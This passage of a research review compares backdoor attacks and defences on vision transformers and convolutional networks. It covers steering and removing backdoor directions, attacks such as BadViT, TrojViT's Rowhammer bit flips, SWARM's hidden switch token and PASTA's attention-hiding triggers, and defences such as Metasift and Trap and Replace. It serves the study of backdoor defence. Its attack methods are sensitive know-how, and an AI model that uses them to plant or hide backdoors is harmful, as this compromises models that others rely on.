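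Some of the all-token success is less informative than it looks, because in the first layers the average difference for a white square lies mostly in the square's own token. Adding that difference to a clean image therefore amounts to pasting in the square. Changes to the class token and to the weights are better evidence of what the model has learned.

### Removing the direction from the weights

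Weight orthogonalisation changes the model permanently. It replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. In the two-number example, r̂ is (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then r̂ᵀW is (2, 3), and r̂ r̂ᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting these leaves a new matrix with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6).

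For the input (1, 0), the old matrix adds (2, 1) to the stream and the new one adds (0.8, −0.6). The part of the output along r̂ was 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The rest of the output is unchanged. Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to the embedding layer and to the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP. For each model they used one direction, taken from the layer where the effect of steering rose most sharply.

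The table gives the averages in percent for the models whose backdoors had an ASR of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered images classified correctly after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
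| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

Blended on CIFAR-100 is the exception and accounts for most of the remaining 6.7%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%. A blended picture looks different in every patch, so the model may use several directions to detect it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same attack almost stopped working on CIFAR-10.

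Clean accuracy can hide damage to the target class. In the two-number example, the model recognises trucks only by the direction that orthogonalisation removes, so it would stop recognising real trucks too. With 100 classes, losing one entirely lowers accuracy by only about one point. Karayalçin and colleagues list a recall figure for each model, evidently the share of clean target-class images that it recognises. These are the CIFAR-100 results at 5% poisoning, in percent. They include two models whose ASR was too low for the averages above. TrojanNN is an attack that computes a small picture to activate chosen neurons and uses it as a fixed trigger.

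| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered images classified correctly after | Target class recognised before | Target class recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 91 | 70 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 53.9 | 22.8 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 89 | 74 |
| BppAttack | 98.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 73 | 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 90 | 0 |

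The TrojanNN model no longer recognises its target class, so an ASR of zero is expected. In that model, the direction evidently represents the target class as much as the trigger. The BadNets result is much better evidence. The model still recognises 70% of real target-class images, yet it never assigns a triggered image to that class, and it classifies triggered images almost as well as clean ones. TrojanNN doesn't always lose the target class either. On TinyImageNet with 10% poisoning, orthogonalisation cut its ASR from 99.8% to 0.8%, while recognition of the target class fell only from 92% to 88%.

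The backdoor may also remain when the original trigger's ASR is low. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired CNNs with two existing methods until the original trigger hardly worked, but still found other small alterations that made the networks assign 63 to 87% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class. They optimised these alterations separately for each image. Such a search can often fool a clean network too, so some of the successes may be ordinary adversarial examples.

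None of this amounts to a defence for a ViT's owner, since calculating the direction takes pairs of images with and without the trigger. An owner who suspects a backdoor would first have to reconstruct the trigger. (The same paper also proposes a check that examines only the weights, which works on some attacks.)

### When the trigger reaches the class token

Steering the class token one layer at a time shows roughly when the trigger's signal reaches that token. Steering in the early layers has almost no effect. The share of clean images that steering sends to the target class then rises steeply over two or three layers. For SSBA, the rise begins around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets.

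The WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack triggers reach the class token relatively early, while Blended and the local triggers, BadNets and TrojanNN, reach it late. Whether a trigger is local or distributed doesn't fully explain the difference, because Blended covers the whole image, as the first three do.

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the early group makes small changes that the model can detect in each token separately. The late group uses a fixed pattern that varies across the image. To recognise Hello Kitty, a model might have to combine an ear in one patch with a bow in another.

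This explanation fits the Blended trigger better than a white square, which may fill only one patch. The square's effect may appear late because a class token that spreads its attention evenly picks up a change in every token but almost none of a change in just one, so the model would first have to learn to attend to the square. The steering experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

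A second experiment measured the same pattern. The researchers searched for pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 that would alter the model's answer on triggered images. On CIFAR-100, this restored the original class for about a fifth to a half of the images. They then compared the resulting change in the class token with the backdoor direction, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for exactly opposite ones. The table gives the average similarity for CIFAR-10 images that returned to their original class, in models with 10% poisoning.

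| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.78 |
| SSBA | −0.64 | −0.88 | −0.95 |
| BppAttack | −0.56 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| TrojanNN | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.81 |
| Blended | −0.21 | −0.64 | −0.96 |
| BadNets | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.85 |

At layer 6, the pixel changes nearly reverse the backdoor direction mainly for the three early attacks, but by layer 10 they do so for every attack. The measure is imperfect, because SSBA already scores −0.72 in the first layer, well before steering the class token has any effect.

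Tiny pixel changes can also activate some backdoors without the trigger. In the CIFAR-100 model with 10% BppAttack poisoning, the same kind of search, starting from clean images and not aimed at any particular class, moved 1,327 of 3,200 images into the target class. At layer 6, the shift in their class tokens had an average similarity of 0.80 to the backdoor direction, compared with 0.23 for images that moved to other classes. With BadNets, only 243 images moved into the target class, and their class tokens had shifted no further along the backdoor direction at layer 6 than those of images that moved to other classes. This is probably because the BadNets trigger, a white square, is too large a change for such faint noise to imitate.

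The checks on other transformers cover only BadNets and WaNet on TinyImageNet. In both DeiT-S and Swin-S, steering with the BadNets direction worked from the first layers when applied to all tokens, but only in the last few layers when applied to the class token. The WaNet direction worked on the class token from around the middle layers. Swin has no class token, so the researchers used the average of its tokens instead.

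### Which attention heads change

In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, often using a ViT as its image encoder. They split the encoder's final vector into the contributions of its attention heads and MLPs. Local triggers mainly affected attention heads, most of them in the last layer, while triggers that covered the whole image mainly affected MLPs across several late layers.

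For local triggers, this fits the finding that the BadNets trigger reaches the class token in the later layers. A square in the corner can influence the class token only through attention, whereas an MLP can respond to a distributed trigger in each token where it appears. Some heads in the last layer kept their usual roles, such as representing colour or location.

In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked at four heads. They fine-tuned one CLIP ViT-L/14 on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images poisoned with BadNets. They used TextSpan to find the five words that best described each head's output, first for images without the trigger and then for images with it. The table counts the words that appear in both lists.

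| Attention head | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Adding the square changes almost nothing in the clean model, but in the backdoored model it replaces nearly all the words for three of the four heads. The fourth head's words stay the same, describing balconies, bathrooms and bedrooms. Two of the heads that change are in layers 20 and 22, so the effect is not limited to the last layer, layer 23.

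This is weak evidence about the whole network, because ViT-L/14 has 384 heads and the table covers four. The words also fit the dataset poorly, since CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, not bedclothes and armchairs. The experiment shows that a trigger can change some heads but not others, but identifying which heads the backdoor needs would require disabling them and measuring the ASR.

### Is the mechanism specific to transformers?

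The backdoor direction also appears in other architectures. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found that poisoned images stand apart from clean ones in the learned features of image classifiers, two years before the vision transformer. *UNICORN* (2023) describes a "compromised direction" in the activations of backdoored networks in general. Abad and colleagues calculated the same kind of average difference in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. As they moved the features of clean images in that direction, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%.

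A backdoored network almost always has such a direction at its last layer. Any network that ends in a linear classifier must shift a triggered image's vector towards the target class, and the average of those shifts is a direction. A consistent direction in the middle of the network is more informative, and CNNs have one there too.

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average difference at five depths in PreActResNets, a type of CNN. The table shows the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that an 18-layer version then classified correctly. The InputAware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

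| Attack | No change | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 91.8 |
| Blended | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 | 93.6 |
| WaNet | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
| InputAware | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |

In ten of 21 combinations of network, dataset and attack, the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The largest gap was 13.4 points. Ahlers and colleagues picked the best depth after seeing the results, so these figures slightly overstate how well the method works.

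It also resembles the all-token steering in ViTs. In both architectures, fixed triggers such as BadNets and Blended produce a usable direction from the start because they change the same pixels in every picture, while WaNet's changes depend on the picture and partly cancel in the average until the network has turned them into a common signal.

The signal takes a different route in each architecture, though. In a CNN it passes through local filters, while in a ViT attention selects which token to copy based on content. Wang and Arora (2025) analysed this selection mathematically in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* and proved that a trigger can take control of a transformer with a single attention head if the trigger is "sufficiently strong but not overly dominant". Their experiments used synthetic data, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a 12-layer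 ViT with many heads.

Even the trigger's dominance of attention has a counterpart in CNNs. The jump that Huang and colleagues saw when they gradually covered a triggered image also appears in CNN encoders. A trigger can therefore override the rest of the image even in a model without attention, which is only the mechanism by which this happens in transformers.

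## What do attacks designed for transformers add?

BadNets and WaNet were designed without transformers in mind. Yuan and colleagues, who compared white squares on ResNets and DeiTs, also built an attack for transformers, called BadViT. With 1% of ImageNet poisoned, a white square had an ASR of 0.02% on DeiT-T, while a square of the same size whose pixels attract the model's attention had an ASR of 100%. Other attacks on transformers work without the original training data, change a few bits of the stored weights, or add an extra token. These attacks show that attackers can exploit attention. But most of these studies did not try the same attack on a CNN, and CNNs also have attacks tailored to them.

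### A square that attracts attention

BadViT searches for pixels that draw as much attention as possible in every layer of a clean pretrained transformer. The attacker pastes the resulting trigger, which looks like a small mosaic, over one patch and otherwise proceeds as in BadNets. The attacker needs the pretrained model's weights and part of its training data, but no control over the training, so the attack suits cases where the victim fine-tunes a public model.

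The search does not use the target class. Clean models assigned only 0.01 to 0.02% of images with the mosaic to that class, so the mosaic is not an adversarial example, and a model has to learn to associate it with the class from the poisoned data.

After one pass through ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 100% on three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, a faster transformer that begins with convolutions. The DeiTs' clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and the LeViTs' accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Even a mosaic of 4 by 4 pixels reached 99.87% on DeiT-T. But a white square also exceeds 96% at this poisoning rate, so lower rates are more informative. The table gives the ASR on DeiT-T in percent.

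| Poisoning rate | BadViT | White square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.00 | 96.29 |
| 4% | 100.00 | 95.64 |
| 2% | 100.00 | 94.19 |
| 1% | 100.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 95.25 | 0.02 |

The white square stops working at a poisoning rate somewhere between 2% and 1%, which is consistent with the failure of Zhu and colleagues' 1% attack on ViT-T. BadViT needs less than a fifth as many poisoned images, but even its lowest rate requires about 2,560, roughly two for every real image of the target class (bullfrogs).

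Attention may explain only part of the gain. A mosaic has far more detail than a white square and rarely occurs in photographs, so even a random mosaic might be easier to learn than the square. The white square is the only control in this test, and the main results for BadViT include no CNN.

A fainter version, in which no pixel changes by more than 4 out of 255, still had an ASR of 98.05%. But the model learns a fairly specific pattern. After training with the full-strength mosaic, it assigned at most 0.53% of images with fainter mosaics to the target class.

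### Reusing the trigger on other tasks

Yuan and colleagues also report that BadViT transfers to other datasets, but they reused only the attack's trigger, a mosaic they had made on ImageNet. They gave DeiT-T a new last layer and fine-tuned it on newly poisoned data. The experiment therefore does not show whether a backdoor planted on ImageNet would survive if a victim fine-tuned the model on clean images from another dataset.

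With 10% poisoning and false labels, the ASR was 100% on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another ten-class set) and photographs of cats and dogs. More surprisingly, the clean-label attack, which put the mosaic on a tenth of the target class and left all labels correct, reached 95.71% on CIFAR-10, 96.39% on STL-10 and 99.96% on cats and dogs.

A tenth of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images. Using 500 randomly chosen images, Nguyen and colleagues' clean-label BadNets attack reached an ASR of only 11.26% on a ViT. The two experiments used different models and training procedures, so trigger design may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low clean-label ASR with an ordinary trigger is weak evidence that a transformer would withstand a better trigger.

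### Other kinds of access

In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who has a trained transformer but none of its training data, such as an insider at a site that distributes models. The attacker fine-tunes a small part of the network on unrelated pictures that all carry the trigger and the target label. This could easily ruin the model, so the attacker designs the trigger to draw attention away from the unrelated background, which makes the model learn mostly about the trigger.

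With CIFAR-10 pictures as the substitute data, the ASR on real ImageNet images was 79.25% for ViT, 97.38% for DeiT and 98.20% for Swin. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points. More attention did not always mean a higher ASR. The trigger received 15.2 times as much attention as the background in DeiT and 7.2 times as much in ViT, but only 1.4 times as much in Swin, which had the highest ASR. (The figure for Swin comes from a different way of measuring attention, so the comparison is rough.)

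Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022), in *TrojViT*, assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights and can alter them in the memory of the computer running it. A hardware weakness called Rowhammer makes it possible to flip individual bits there. The attacker could also be a developer who publishes an altered model. The trigger covers the patches that most affect the target class's score, and its pixels attract the model's attention and favour that class.

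Changing 345 bits in DeiT-S was enough for an ASR of 99.64% on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points. The model has 22 million eight-bit weights, so this is about two bits in a million. Unlike BadViT's trigger, this one is partly an adversarial example, since the unaltered DeiT-S already assigned 31.23% of triggered images to the target class.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the parts of their design separately, with a looser limit on the number of bits. A trigger placed on the most influential patches had an ASR of 96.84% and a clean accuracy of 77.49%. Adding the goal of attracting attention raised these to 99.98% and 79.23%. This goal improved the attack, especially at preserving accuracy, but most of the ASR did not depend on it.

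Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, exploit a transformer's ability to accept additional tokens. In prompt tuning, a user adapts a frozen model to a new task by training a few extra tokens, called prompts, that enter the network along with the image. In their attack, SWARM, a dishonest cloud provider trains the prompts and keeps one more token, the switch. When the provider adds the switch, the model assigns images containing the trigger to the target class, but otherwise it classifies even these images correctly, so a user who tests the model without the switch finds nothing wrong.

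SWARM had an average attack success rate of 97.90% across visual tasks with only 1,000 labelled images each. The attack requires a provider who runs the model for the victim, and such a provider could also swap in a different model or falsify the answers. Compared with these alternatives, the switch is mainly useful because it uses fewer resources and is less conspicuous, since one token takes almost no storage.

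### Contributing data without knowing the model

All the attackers above know the model's weights. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, studied an attacker who only contributes correctly labelled images and doesn't know which architecture the victim will train. This attacker uses their own transformer to design the trigger and then to make the poisoned images as in the Hidden Trigger attack.

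The trigger is designed to make the last attention layer's output on triggered images resemble its output on images of the target class, and to make the network rely on an area around the trigger. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for one source class when the victim trains a DeiT.

| Dataset | Random trigger | First goal only | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.05 | 92.71 | 96.03 |
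| GTSRB | 48.80 | 93.12 | 96.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.19 | 89.12 | 96.19 |
| TinyImageNet | 48.89 | 90.93 | 96.36 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first goal, making triggered images resemble the target class inside the network. This goal uses an attention layer, but the same idea would apply to a CNN's last layers. The second goal, which concerns the parts of the image the network attends to, adds three to seven points.

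The attack was weaker on other transformers, with an ASR of 79% to 92% when the victim trained ViT-Small or CaiT. The ASR also depended on the poisoning rate, falling to about 78% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB at a rate of 2%. Gong and colleagues report that their attack outperformed several earlier ones. Their comparison with WaNet deserves little weight, because they measured an ASR of only 4.6% to 19.7% for it, whereas Doan and colleagues found nearly 100% on the same kinds of network.

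### Does the trigger work in other positions?

As described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that a trigger can tolerate being moved in a ViT but not in a small CNN, and they credit self-attention. The arithmetic of the first attention layer makes this plausible. A token is the sum of what the patch contains and a position embedding, so (leaving out normalisation) its attention score is also a sum:

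score = content part + position part

Moving the trigger to another patch changes only the position part of its attention score. Suppose the content part is 6, and the position part is 2 at the original patch and −1 at a distant one. If the other 196 tokens each have a score of 0, the trigger's share of attention falls from 94% to 43%. For a weaker trigger with a content part of 2, the share falls from 22% to about 1%.

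Two results are consistent with this. When the researchers made a centred trigger stronger, its ASR averaged over all positions rose from 67.01% to 98.89%. A faint trigger learned in the top-left corner worked only in that corner's row and column, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that patches in the same row or column have similar position embeddings.

The comparison with CNNs is weaker. The small CNN had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Unlike a convolution, a fully connected layer normally has separate weights for each position, so the sensitivity to position may come from those last two layers. The two networks were also trained on different datasets, and only the ViT was pretrained. The researchers moved the trigger one pixel at a time in the CNN tests but a whole patch at a time in the ViT tests, so for the ViT it always lined up with the patch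 grid. A shift of half a patch might have weakened it considerably.

A further test on a pretrained ResNet-18 removes some of these differences. On ImageNet, the average ASR was 5.04% for a small trigger and 7.52% for a larger one, and both worked only near their original position. This is better evidence for a real difference between the CNN and the ViT, but it covers only one CNN and one starting position, the top-left corner. Corners were also poor positions in the ViT. In a CNN, a trigger in the corner lies next to the blank border that convolutions add around an image, so the network may learn the trigger and the border together. However, Wu and colleagues found a CNN trigger that worked in another corner.

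Zheng and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that position matters in ViTs and not in CNNs. They attacked a ViT with the trigger in two positions and got ASRs of 89.6% and 94.7%, but they assumed the result for CNNs instead of measuring it. They also studied how the choice of position affects the attack, whereas Liu and colleagues moved the trigger after the model had learned it.

Even on transformers, how well an attack works after its trigger is moved depends heavily on the trigger. The table gives each attack's ASR on ViT-Base, in percent, averaged over all trigger positions. All of these attacks exceeded 97% at the original position.

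| Attack | Ten ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.27 | 14.54 | 1.17 | 11.24 |
| DBIA | 13.51 | 34.12 | 2.33 | 51.27 |
| BadViT | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.83 | 99.84 |
| PASTA | 98.87 | 99.97 | 97.70 | 99.99 |

Liu and colleagues built their observation into a full attack, PASTA, whose four results average 99.13%. The attacker controls the training, shows the model the trigger in several positions, and alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. BadViT does about as well without being trained for several positions, so PASTA's advance is to combine tolerance of changes in position with a nearly invisible trigger. A trigger's strength can't be the only thing that determines whether it works in new positions, because the BadNets trigger alters ImageNet pictures about 17 times as much as PASTA's and hardly works outside its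 original position.

PASTA lowers clean accuracy only slightly on three of the datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy falls by 3.96 points, from 77.34% to 73.38%, although the paper's text gives the largest loss as 2.96. The researchers repeated the full attack on four more transformers, where its success rate averaged 99.74% over all trigger positions. They did not try the full attack on a CNN, which might also tolerate changes in the trigger's position if it were trained with the trigger in several positions.

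### Backdoors that do not attract attention

A trigger that captures attention shows up on an attention map, and some defences look for it there. PASTA therefore also trains the model to produce similar attention maps for the triggered and clean versions of an image. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two maps was 0.37, compared with 2.69 for BadNets and 8.89 for BadViT. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier attack by Wang, Wang and Jing hides a faint trigger in the parts of the image that already receive the most attention.

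Capturing attention is one way to backdoor a transformer, but these attacks suggest that it isn't necessary. Liu and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" how the model detects their trigger. The trigger may change a token's value instead of its attention weight. A token with 0.5% of the attention and a value of strength 220 adds 1.1 to the class token, the same as one with 22% of the attention and a value of strength 5. Small effects in many layers could also add up.

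### Tailored attacks on CNNs

Only some of these studies tested their method on a CNN. Yang and colleagues' attack, SWARM, had an ASR above 96% on the CNN ConvNeXt as well as on Swin, so its switch evidently depends more on trainable prompts than on self-attention.

Lv and colleagues had much less success with DBIA on CNNs. On ResNet50, the ASR reached only 33.65%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.90% to 61.55%, and the results on VGG19 were no better. CNNs have no attention weights, so the method has to rely on heat maps that estimate which pixels matter. The failure shows that DBIA suits transformers, but other attacks that don't need the training data may still work on CNNs. Lv and colleagues mention one, an older attack called TrojanNN, though it requires far more computation on a large model.

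Attacks designed for CNNs also work less well on transformers. Zheng and colleagues applied two bit-flipping attacks made for CNNs, TBT and ProFlip, to DeiT-S. Both had an attack success rate of about 95%, but clean accuracy dropped by 9 to 11 points, which the model's owner would probably notice.

Attacks designed for CNNs can work on CNNs with as few bit changes as TrojViT needs on a transformer. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) reports an ASR of 95% on ResNet-18, also on ImageNet, after changing 10 of the network's 88 million bits. TrojViT changed 345 bits in DeiT-S, which is about twice as large, and its ASR was about five points higher. The two attacks use different triggers and choose bits differently, so the lower count does not show that ResNet-18 is more vulnerable. For the same reason, BadViT's 100% ASR on DeiT does not show that a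 CNN would resist an equally well-designed trigger.

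## Do defences developed on convolutional networks work on transformers?

Researchers developed most backdoor defences on CNNs, and some of them work much less well on vision transformers. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on these defences and ran their own experiments. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after applying the Trap and Replace defence was about 7% on the CNN DenseNet-121 and about 51% on ViT-B/16. But the architecture is only sometimes the reason a defence fails. On ImageNet, most of the defences they tested also failed on CNNs, and two other methods, a training procedure and a detector, have worked well on transformers.

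### What defences inspect

Defences can inspect the training data, the inputs, the network's internal features or its weights. Those that inspect weights usually depend most on the architecture.

Fine-pruning is an early defence developed on convolutional networks. A convolutional layer has many channels, each the output of one filter across the whole image. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active channels, which may serve only the backdoor, and fine-tunes the rest on clean images. A ViT's attention layers and MLPs have no such channels. The defender could remove hidden units of the MLPs, or some of the 768 numbers in each token, but the backdoor may share all of those numbers with other features. In the earlier two-number example, the backdoor direction was (3, 4). Deleting the second number leaves (3, 0), so part of the signal survives, and the model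 also loses everything else that number represented.

Wu and colleagues point out that three of the pruning defences in their benchmark, ANP, EP and BNP, use information from batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel by its average and spread over many images. ViTs normally use layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own average and spread and stores no statistics about the training data. ConvNeXt, a CNN, also uses layer normalisation, so these methods would need changes on some CNNs too.

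Defences that inspect features are easier to adapt to transformers. Spectral signatures, for instance, uses one vector per image from late in the network, and in a ViT the class token can supply it. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) takes a little more work. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and trains the original to imitate the copy's "attention maps". These maps summarise where a convolutional layer responds most strongly and are unrelated to self-attention. To compute them on a ViT, the defender first has to arrange the tokens back into a grid.

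Methods that inspect training data often rely on how a network learns. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), for example, works when a network starts from random weights and learns the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. A pretrained ViT already recognises most objects, so it may fit the clean images first and the mislabelled poisoned ones later, which would reverse the order ABL depends on.

STRIP inspects single inputs. The defender mixes the suspect picture with several others and measures the entropy of each prediction,

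H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all classes. Suppose a cat with the white square, mixed with a picture of a ship, still gets 97% for "truck" and 3% for "cat". Its entropy is 0.13. If an ordinary cat in the same mixture gets 25% for each of four classes, its entropy is 1.39. Low entropy in mixture after mixture suggests a trigger.

STRIP uses only the model's outputs, so it runs on a ViT without changes, but it relies on the trigger working on almost any picture. The ImageNet attacks of Subramanya and colleagues don't fit this assumption well because they used only one source class at a time. Mixing a triggered picture of a mountain bike with a picture of a dog could easily stop the backdoor from working, and the entropy would then be high, as it is for a clean picture. This would be a problem on a CNN too.

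Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern t that send many clean images to that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. If nine classes need masks of about 3,000 pixels and "truck" needs only 250, "truck" is probably the target of a backdoor. The search works on any network whose gradients the defender can compute, but it assumes a small, fixed trigger, which some attacks, such as WaNet, do not use.

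Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on ten poisoned models. The detectors found BadNets on several architectures, and also AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern of adversarial noise. They missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks, so the attack seems to have mattered more than the network.

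### Trap and Replace on four networks

Little is known about defences on transformers because of the models and datasets researchers have used. Most of the 183 papers in the review tested one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet. Over 73% used MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth used ImageNet.

Abad and colleagues therefore ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defences against five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus) on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. They used the MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

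Trap and Replace showed one of the largest differences between architectures. The defender trains the network so that the backdoor ends up in its final part, then discards that part and trains a new one on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the ASR averaged over the attacks was about 7% on DenseNet-121, where clean accuracy was about 63%, and about 51% on ViT-B/16. The average ASR over all four networks was between 17.5% and 26.7%, depending on the poisoning rate. If each network counted equally, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 together averaged around 10% or less, so only the ViT had a high ASR.

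The attacks were about equally strong on DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 before the defence, as this table of undefended ASRs on CIFAR-100 shows (in percent).

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Blended | 49.6 | 99.5 |
| WaNet | 45.3 | 45.5 |
| AdvDoor | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Narcissus | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 77.4 |

Blended was twice as successful on the ViT as on DenseNet-121, but this explains little of the gap. If all five attacks are weighted equally, a defence that stopped every attack except Blended would leave an average success rate of 20% on the ViT and 10% on DenseNet-121. For the average to reach 51%, at least three attacks must still have worked to some extent.

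The defence may have failed because of where it cuts the network. Karayalçin and colleagues found that some triggers took effect in a ViT's class token around the middle layers. If the defender discards only layers after that point, much of the backdoor stays in the layers they keep. Abad and colleagues themselves see the result as a sign that the defence is tuned for CNNs.

The networks probably differed in pretraining as well as architecture. Without an attack, the ViT classified 91.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and the three CNNs 72 to 79%. A ViT almost certainly needs pretraining to reach 91% on a dataset this small, whereas the CNNs' figures are typical of training from scratch. The gap between 7% and 51% may therefore be partly due to the difference between fine-tuning a pretrained network and training a new one.

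### Most defences fail on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the differences between architectures mattered less because most defences failed on all of them. The table gives percentages averaged over the four networks, at a poisoning rate of 5%. I-BAU searches for small changes that fool the model on many images and trains it to ignore them. BadExpert and Scale-Up try to recognise triggered inputs, and Metasift picks out a clean subset of the training data.

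| Defence | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | ImageNet ASR | ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Scale-Up | 78.0 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 19.0 |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |

A low ASR is useful only if the model can still recognise images. I-BAU cut the ASR to 4.4% on ImageNet, but it also cut clean accuracy to 1.7%. After NAD, the models were no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Their ASR was 50% whether or not the data had been poisoned, probably because each model put every image into a single class, which was the target class in half of the runs.

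Only Metasift worked, reducing the attack success rate to about 1% or less on all four architectures while keeping clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The ViT with Metasift was the most usable combination. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift left clean accuracy at only 9 to 13%. This may be because a small clean subset is enough to adjust a network already trained on ImageNet but far too small to train one on CIFAR-100, though the experiments do not test this.

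Some defences did not finish running. PDB, which trains a harmless backdoor into the model to override the attacker's, was one of the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but exceeded the ten-hour time limit on ImageNet. Other runs needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. These failures come from the size of the dataset, so a different architecture would not prevent them.

### A decoy branch

Zhu and colleagues tested a defence called Trapping and Removing against BadNets attacks on three sizes of ViT. It is different from Trap and Replace, despite the similar name. Before training, the defender adds a small second network, the shortcut, that runs alongside the main one from the input to the classifier. A trigger is simpler than a cat or a truck, so the shortcut tends to learn it first. After training, the defender deletes the shortcut, which removes the backdoor.

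Left alone, the main network would eventually learn the trigger as well. The method therefore adjusts how much each branch contributes to the prediction for each image. If E_main and E_short are the entropies of the two branches' predictions, the main network's weight is

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_short)

and the shortcut gets the rest. If the main network's entropy is 1.5 and the shortcut's is 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the less certain branch counts for more. This gives the main network a chance to learn easy clean images that the shortcut learned first. Four further terms in the loss push the branches towards different features and different predictions. Without them, on a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, BadNets kept an ASR of 99.91%, and with them it fell to 0%.

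For CNNs, the shortcut is a short stack of convolutions. For ViTs, Zhu and colleagues replaced these with six transformer blocks, half as many as in the main network. The table shows the ImageNet results in percent, excluding the two cases in which the attack had failed from the start.

| Network and poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
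| ViT-T, 10% | 97.89 | 0.76 | 71.08 | 69.82 |
| ViT-S, 10% | 98.12 | 0.61 | 78.99 | 78.89 |
| ViT-B, 10% | 97.27 | 0.08 | 81.55 | 81.79 |
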